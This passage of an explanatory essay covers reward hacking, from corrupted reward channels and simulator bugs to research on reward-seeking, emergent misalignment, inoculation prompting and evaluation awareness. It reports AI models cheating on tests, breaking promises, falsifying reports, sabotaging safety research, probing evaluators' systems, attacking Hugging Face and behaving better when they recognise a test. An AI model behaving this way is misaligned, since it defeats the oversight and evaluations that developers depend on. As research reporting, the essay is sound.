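A channel that reverses every reward is far-fetched, so the paper also considers cases in which only a few states are corrupt and many others offer high rewards. These assumptions help less than one might expect. The paper compares an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, which it tries to maximize. With 100 states that might be corrupt, each agent can miss 0.99 of a possible 1 in true reward per step. Both settle on the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, they observe no evidence of the corruption.

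In an experiment on a small grid, one square showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares, each truly worth 0.9. Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring, spent almost all its time on the square with the false reward. With four goal squares, its average observed reward after a million steps was 0.92 and its average true reward was 0.009.

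Another agent chose at random among the squares whose observed reward exceeded a threshold, a method called quantilisation. Depending on the threshold, its average true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goal squares, and between 0.05 and 0.38 with one. This agent could not tell which square was corrupt either. It did better because it did not always pick the square with the highest observed reward, and it benefited from having more good squares to choose from.

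### Feedback from elsewhere

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns about a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower breaks the robot's sensor, every reading about the shower comes from a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

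Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts what the agent observes there. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 if the second state is corrupt, or both 1 if the first is. With decoupled feedback, the agent can get a report on both rewards from each state. If both reports are "0 and 1", any other pair of true rewards would require both states to be corrupt, so the agent knows the true rewards are 0 and 1.

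More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can find a state's true reward if it gets a report from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven reports are enough, because at most three can be wrong and the other four must agree. The paper suggests that stories about how people behave, or occasional careful evaluations by a person, could supply such reports. Watching a person act is less reliable, because it mainly reveals the value of states near the agent's current one.

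The majority vote works for a broken sensor, because the sensor affects what the agent observes in only one place and reports from other places can correct it. But if seven rooms all hold copies of a written objective that fails to forbid the gap, using the gap will earn full marks in all seven. Correcting a wrong objective by comparing reports takes a source that does not share the mistake, such as a person who knows why the gap is off limits.

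Even then, the agent learns only that the observed reward was too high. If a person says that arriving through the wall is worth nothing, the cause could be the gap, the collision bug or the sensor fault. The agent can change its behaviour without knowing which, but an engineer has to know in order to repair the set-up.

### Ease of discovery, precision and payoff

Real faults rarely produce identical data. They differ in how easily a search finds them, how precisely the learner must act to exploit them, and how much doing so raises the score.

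Some tricks can be reached gradually from a wide range of starting points, because every small step towards them raises the score. If a controller has one adjustable number and fitness rises steadily with it, about half of all random mutations are improvements. Other tricks work only within a narrow window. Suppose the window is 0.01 wide and mutations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About 1 mutation in 1,900 lands in the window if it is 2 units from the current value, and about 1 in 750,000 if it is 4 units away.

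The kind of fault does not determine whether the score rises gradually as a learner approaches a trick or only once it performs the trick. Sims's swimmers exploited a simulator bug, but the energy they gained rose steadily with the speed of their twitching, so evolution could approach the trick gradually. The Q*bert bug required the agent to finish a level in one particular way. Wrong objectives vary in the same way. Krcah's measure rewarded every extra bit of height, while the CoastRunners boat had to time its circles to the reappearing targets.

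A trick can also be easy to find because it is near where the learner starts. To encourage exploration in the video game Pokémon Red, Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent left its starting room but stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Reaching the next town would have taken much longer. When Whidden required a larger difference before a screen counted as new, the agent explored the rest of the map.

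Designers sometimes hide a trick from a learner without meaning to. Simulations of walking robots usually restart when the robot's body drops below a certain height, which saves computing time. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for as many different gaits as possible. Their robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. This movement had presumably always been possible in the simulator, but the restart rule ended each attempt before it could score well.

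A stronger search can find tricks that a weaker one misses. One NetHack agent discovered that hallucinating could count as finding the Oracle, which earlier algorithms had not discovered. The agent received an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of what progress in the game looks like, and its developers suspected that this led it to explore rarer parts of the game. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar surprise in Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulation of a running animal. A better-optimized agent learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator.

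A learner that finds a trick must also be able to repeat it. Most learners act partly at random during training, so a trick that needs a long, exact sequence of moves often fails. If each move goes wrong 10 percent of the time, a sequence of 20 exact moves succeeds in only about 12 percent of attempts. If success scores 100 and failure scores 0, the trick averages about 12, less than a behaviour that tolerates mistakes and reliably scores 20. Everitt and colleagues suggest that learners may rarely take over their own reward channels for this reason, since doing so may require very deliberate sequences of actions.

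A very large score, such as one caused by an overflow, can dominate one kind of training and barely affect another. Suppose 99 runs return 10 each and one run finds a trick that returns 1,000. In the basic form of REINFORCE, that run carries slightly more weight than the other 99 combined. With rank-based fitness, the trick gets 0.5 and the candidate ranked just below it gets 0.49, so the trick has little more influence than a slight improvement would.

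### Planners

A planner uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the actions with the best predicted return. If its model is the one the designers had in mind, it will not plan to exploit a simulator bug, because the bug is not in the model.

In the wall example, such a planner's model treats the wall as solid. The planner predicts a score of 10 from taking the corridor and only 7 from trying the wall first, because that would waste a step to the wall, a failed push and a step back. So it takes the corridor, and more planning with the same model doesn't change that choice. Planning with the designers' model has different effects in the three histories.

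| History | Learner that starts with random moves | Planner with the designers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Real gap | Finds the route in about 1 run in 16 | Uses the route in its first plan |
| Collision bug | The same | Misses the route until it passes through the wall by accident |
| Sensor fault | The same | Misses the route until it sets off the sensor by accident |

The planner's model includes the gap because the designers meant the building to have one, and their written objective does not rule out using it. A planner can therefore find the consequences of a wrong objective without trying anything. A planner that knew the rules of CoastRunners, including the reappearing targets, could in principle have worked out before moving the boat that circling the lagoon scores well.

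The planner will tend to find the other two faults sooner if it experiments more. Suppose it makes a random move 10 percent of the time, choosing equally among four directions. The chance that it makes both moves needed to go through the wall is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600 runs. An agent that moves entirely at random would make them a hundred times as often. But if the planner corrects its model after going through the wall, it can use the shortcut in the next run, while REINFORCE usually needs many updates to change an agent's usual behavior.

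This protection disappears if the planner looks ahead by running the faulty simulator, because its predictions then include the bug. A planner that learns its model from recordings may also exploit errors in that model, such as the vanishing fireballs in the learned version of Doom.

The planner also does not identify a bug as a bug. Given the same starting model and data, it would make the same plans in all three histories. Its plans differ only because the designers' model already contains the gap but not the other two faults.

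For these learners, then, the kind of fault matters only because it affects how easy the trick is to find, how exactly they have to perform it and how much reward it brings. If any push against the wall sets off the goal sensor, that fault will probably shape training more than a collision bug that needs one exact angle, even when both routes return 18.

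## Whether the difference matters to AI agents that know they are being graded

A language-model agent reads its task in words and has learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about exams, cheating and software bugs. It can often work out what its designers probably meant, which an evolved swimmer could not do. The argument that a learner treats every kind of fault alike assumed that the faults produce identical observations as well as identical scores, but this agent's observations include the prompt.

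Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and supplies a test with three lists. The agent can represent three things separately: the user's wish for a function that works on every list, the test itself, and the evaluator that runs the test and records a pass. A correct function normally satisfies all three, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which one it is trying to satisfy.

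The three aims lead to different behavior if the test contains a mistake, such as an expected answer that puts 3 before 2. An agent that aims to do what the user wants writes a correct function, fails the test and reports the mistake. One that aims to pass the test adds a special case for the faulty list. One that aims to get a good grade from the evaluator also adds the special case if only a program will check the result, but not if it expects a person to read the code and mark it down.

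In the earlier wall example, the shortcut could come from a real gap, a collision bug or a faulty goal sensor. Suppose the agent can read the architect's floor plan. If the plan shows a solid wall, an agent that tries to do what the designers want takes the corridor, whether the fault is in the collision code or the sensor. If the plan shows a gap, that agent has to judge whether the designers would mind it using the gap. An agent that tries to satisfy the evaluator takes the shortcut in all three cases, unless it expects to lose points. It uses the kind of fault only to predict what the evaluator will notice.

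### Exploiting a training reward and cheating on a task

People use "reward hacking" both for exploiting a faulty training reward and for cheating on a task stated in the prompt. A model exploits a training reward when the reward favours behaviour the developers did not want and training makes that behaviour more common. A model cheats on a stated task when it takes a shortcut that the instructions, or their obvious purpose, rule out. A record of one task may be enough to show cheating, but showing that a model exploited its training reward requires knowing what the reward was.

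The two can occur separately, but they often occur together, because a coding model rewarded for passing weak tests can learn to cheat on tests in general.

| | The model cheats on a stated task | The model does not cheat on a stated task |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded the unwanted behaviour | A coding model learns to write code that works only on the tests | A chatbot learns to flatter people because they rate flattery highly |
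| Training did not reward it | A model learns persistence from accurately scored tasks, then cheats when a task is impossible | None |

ChatGPT's goblin habit, which OpenAI traced to a reward model, is a real example of an unwanted habit that doesn't involve cheating on a task. The persistent model is hypothetical, but it shows why cheating on a test doesn't prove that a developer once rewarded cheating. Scores on an outside evaluation usually don't feed back into training.

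Repairing the training tasks corrects faulty rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during a large reinforcement-learning run. Some environments leaked answers, and others had broken tasks, including problems with no text. The researchers had audited the environments beforehand, but they write that the real test came when increasingly capable agents tried to maximize the reward. Repairs like these might do little to prevent cheating that grew out of persistence. Preventing that may require training a model to admit that it has failed.

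### Reward as a cause and as a goal

In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained by reward need not have reward as its goal. A high return only strengthens the actions that led to it, so training can produce a habit that earns a high score even in a system that has no representation of the score.

The CoastRunners boat may have been like this, since it needed only to turn at the right moments to circle the lagoon. In another well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which taught it to run to the right through each level without making the coin its goal.

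Turner's argument leaves open whether some systems come to aim at reward. A language model may know a lot about how companies train and test models like it. Working out what the evaluator wants is useful in almost every training task, so reinforcement learning might strengthen that strategy along with more specific habits.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how far this has happened. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its evaluator, or "grader", and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring program in training, a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use. The model may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

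The CoastRunners agent doesn't count as a reward-seeker under this definition, although Højmark and colleagues accept that the boundary is blurred because awareness comes in degrees. A reward-seeker doesn't have to cheat. When the evaluator rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that shares the developers' aims.

### Training in opposite beliefs

To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research change what a model believes its evaluator rewards and observe whether its behaviour changes to match. They did not put the evaluator's preference in the prompt because the preferences they invented are often implausible, so a model might not believe them. A capable model might also recognize the prompt as a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

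They instead train the model on invented documents. For each belief, they write a description of a world in which it is true. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The model under study then learns to predict these documents, much as it learned from ordinary text. The documents cover only what the evaluator and other authorities prefer, and leave out examples of AI models acting on those preferences, which the model could simply imitate.

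Changing one belief at a time did not work. The team had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. A model whose goal is to help its users could likewise copy the evaluator's preferences because it assumes users share them.

The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the evaluator prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, while users prefer loops. Another copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

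R(evaluator prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(evaluator prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive result means the model sides with the evaluator. A rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues often compare odds, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic scale. Going from 50 to 67 percent roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 98 to 99 percent.

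To test the method, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the evaluator, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most comparisons, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the evaluator in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this result to that version rather than the method, because it had learned its aim least well and the original model already favoured the evaluator.

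### Broken promises in o3's training

The team then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team tested every combination of three coding-style features, all six pairings of four authorities and both directions of preference, which required retraining 36 copies of each checkpoint.

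On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the evaluator against each of three other authorities: users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Results for pairs of authorities that did not include the evaluator changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority. The increase varied in size, and in some tasks the evidence for it was mixed.

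A preference for loops is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, an agent needs a restricted tool to finish its programming work, but it can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The documents described either an evaluator that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or an evaluator that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

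| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the evaluator rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the evaluator rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it received any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Documents in which the evaluator appeared to reward honesty made it mostly honest, even though its developers' leaders now appeared to want the task finished. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break the promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about promises made honesty more prominent, whatever the model believed about rewards.

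The pattern was similar in a second task, where an agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. In some records, the late checkpoint mentioned both authorities in its written reasoning and chose the evaluator's preference, but the researchers selected these examples because they were striking.

### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat on the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 percentage points towards the evaluator's preference, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted 86 points. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

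The documents did not mention the exploits that these models had learned. Learning only a few tricks for passing tests would not explain why the gpt-oss model changed its coding style more readily to suit an evaluator. Its large shift suggests that training in one kind of cheating had strengthened a broader tendency to please evaluators, which is closer to treating reward as a goal than anything the CoastRunners boat did.

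Kimi's smaller shift matches Redwood's impression that the model had absorbed its training less strongly. The shift may also have been smaller because the documents described OpenAI's evaluator and leadership, which were perhaps less relevant to a model from another company.

These results depend on the documents having changed only the intended beliefs, but training on them could have altered the model in other ways. The researchers also adjusted their method many times before it worked reliably. Each reported rate comes from a single retrained copy of the model. When the team repeated one earlier experiment five times, the final rates were between 82 and 86 percent, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. The rise during training was also measured in one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks.

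A null result would be hard to interpret because the documents might not have taken effect. Future models may also recognize that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would otherwise behave.

### The same exploit, with and without permission

A model that learns to exploit its training tasks can pick up other bad behaviour too. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL", a study of models trained on coding tasks they could pass by cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to fake agreement with their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from one narrow bad behaviour to many others emergent misalignment.

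MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the models in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, but left the tests and rewards as easy to exploit as before. The models still learned to hack, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

This is a form of inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues introduced in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) for models that learn from example answers. They add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. For instance, if the example programs work only on the supplied tests, they add a request for a program that works only on those tests. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without much loss of useful skills. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculation.

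One explanation is that the instruction accounts for the cheating, so the model does not have to learn that it is the kind of system that cheats. A calculation in probability illustrates the idea. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an assistant disregards what people want. Such an assistant cheats half the time, while an ordinary one cheats 1 percent of the time. If it cheats once against its instructions, the chance that it disregards people's wishes rises to

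(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34 percent

If someone has permitted the cheating and both kinds of assistant cheat half the time, the same act leaves the chance at 1 percent. Training does not do this calculation, but it may adjust a model's general character in a similar way.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. When the model learned to cheat without an inoculating instruction permitting it, its final misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. The score averages ten measures, including how often the model frames a colleague for wrongdoing. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

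### Limits of inoculation

Writing the permission into a prompt works only if the developer controls the prompts. Jose and Stastny therefore used about 56,000 invented documents to try to teach the model in advance that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then described hacking favourably and defended that view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than with no inoculation.

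Their explanation is that ordinary text had already taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents changed its statements about hacking without breaking that association. The documents may even have strengthened it. Other documents linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, and the model did reason in that style more often after it learned to cheat. So, at least with one model and one set of tasks, the documents could create a new association but failed to override an old one.

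This result also bears on Højmark and colleagues' method, which relies on invented documents to change models' beliefs. In their experiments, the documents changed the models' behavior, including whether the models kept a promise. That is stronger evidence of changed beliefs than a change in what models say, but it doesn't show that the new beliefs would survive further training.

Not every attempt to reproduce inoculation prompting has succeeded. Jose and Stastny mention a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

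The protection can also depend on the wording of later prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculating instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Training a model on its own outputs, or including written reasoning in the examples, reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. Those conditions are closer to the reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses, but the study did not test reinforcement learning itself.

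They found the same weakness when they diluted bad training examples with good ones. When insecure computer code made up 90 percent of the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4 percent of ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, the rate was 25 percent. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would have concluded there was almost no problem.

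### Why permission matters to the word "bug"

The robots in NERO evolved their wiggle regardless of what the developers called it. A language model's training data, however, can include a description of the cheating. In the experiments by MacDiarmid and by Jose and Stastny, that description affected what else the model learned, even though the same kind of cheating earned the same reward.

Correcting faulty code stops an exploit from earning points. But a model that has already used the exploit may have learned to disregard what people want, and the correction doesn't undo that. Telling the model that the exploit is allowed can limit this damage, but it doesn't fix the test. A developer who finds a hole in a test therefore has to consider whether the model treated the exploit as allowed or as cheating, as well as how to fix the code.

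The experiments varied permission, though, and did not compare a wrong objective, a simulator bug and an evaluator exploit under the same instructions. The kind of fault may affect whether a model considers an exploit permitted. A player may regard using a glitch in a game's physics as fair play but changing the score as cheating, and a model that has learned from human writing might make the same distinction.

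Some evidence suggests that models treat such cases differently. In the games by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 often exploited a planted bug but never opened a file containing the answer. The two shortcuts also differed in how easy they were to find and use, so the model's choices may not reflect a view about which was legitimate.

Højmark and colleagues cite a more direct finding by Anthropic about Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to exploit and those that were hard, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the evaluator, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Fable 5 therefore had some internal information about whether it could exploit its environment, but the finding doesn't show that this information distinguished between faults in the objective,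 the environment and the evaluator.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment from November 2026 that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

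The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative". The comparison used only one change of wording because such tests are expensive. The shortcut was also obvious and not typical of real tasks. The post's title originally described Fable 5.2 as "Very, Very Paranoid", but the author changed it after a reader raised doubts in a comment.

Fable 5.2 also cheated very little across most of a wider benchmark, averaging about 10 percent compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of that 10 percent came from the model misdescribing its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. Before looking more closely, the author thought these cases were mistakes by the grader. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate programming task with weaknesses that nobody had planted as a trap. The author's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders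 about as often as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement is limited to recognizable traps.

We would expect the drop from 34 to 7 percent if the model seeks reward and thinks the benchmark penalizes cheating. But the model might also have inferred from the added line that the people running the task cared about how it behaved, and changed its behavior to respect their wishes. Højmark and colleagues had the same difficulty when they changed one belief at a time. To separate the explanations, a test would need to make what the evaluator rewards conflict with what the user wants.

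Either way, a low cheating rate in a recognizable test, including the low rates that Gray Swan reports, is weaker evidence about a model's behaviour elsewhere. The same concern applies to Anthropic's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43 percent of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36 percent for Opus 5.5, reached a threshold meant to show that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

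### Whether models admit to cheating

Asking a model whether it cheated might reveal whether it distinguishes an allowed solution from a forbidden one. AISI tried this after cybersecurity tests in which agents had to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

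All five models cheated in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, each based on 475 runs.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

A language model labelled the runs and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter as well as ability.

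When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they did not reliably acknowledge it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often presented it as allowed. This could be dishonesty, but AISI says the models could also have misunderstood the rules. An agent told to break into one computer may understand the limits of that task differently from the people who set it.

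The models' written reasoning did not settle the matter either. It often did not address the cheating at all, but in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Misunderstanding can't explain those cases as easily, because the model had at least raised the question.

One test was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model kept looking for a way to succeed and eventually tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from the open internet, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage and leaked no information. The case shows that a mistake in the environment can lead an agent to go after the evaluator.

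### The Hugging Face break-in

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. It reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how their cybersecurity evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers.

GenProg had no representation of the scoring program it fooled. If METR is right, the AI agents looked for information about the scoring, which is a more direct sign that they represented an evaluator and considered its judgement important.

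Someone can want to know how a test works without having bad intentions. A student, for example, may ask about the marking scheme in order to do the work properly. Breaking into another organization's systems to find out is much harder to defend. But METR was inferring a motive from what had already happened. Measuring reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it would require changing what such agents believe about the scoring and seeing whether they still attack.
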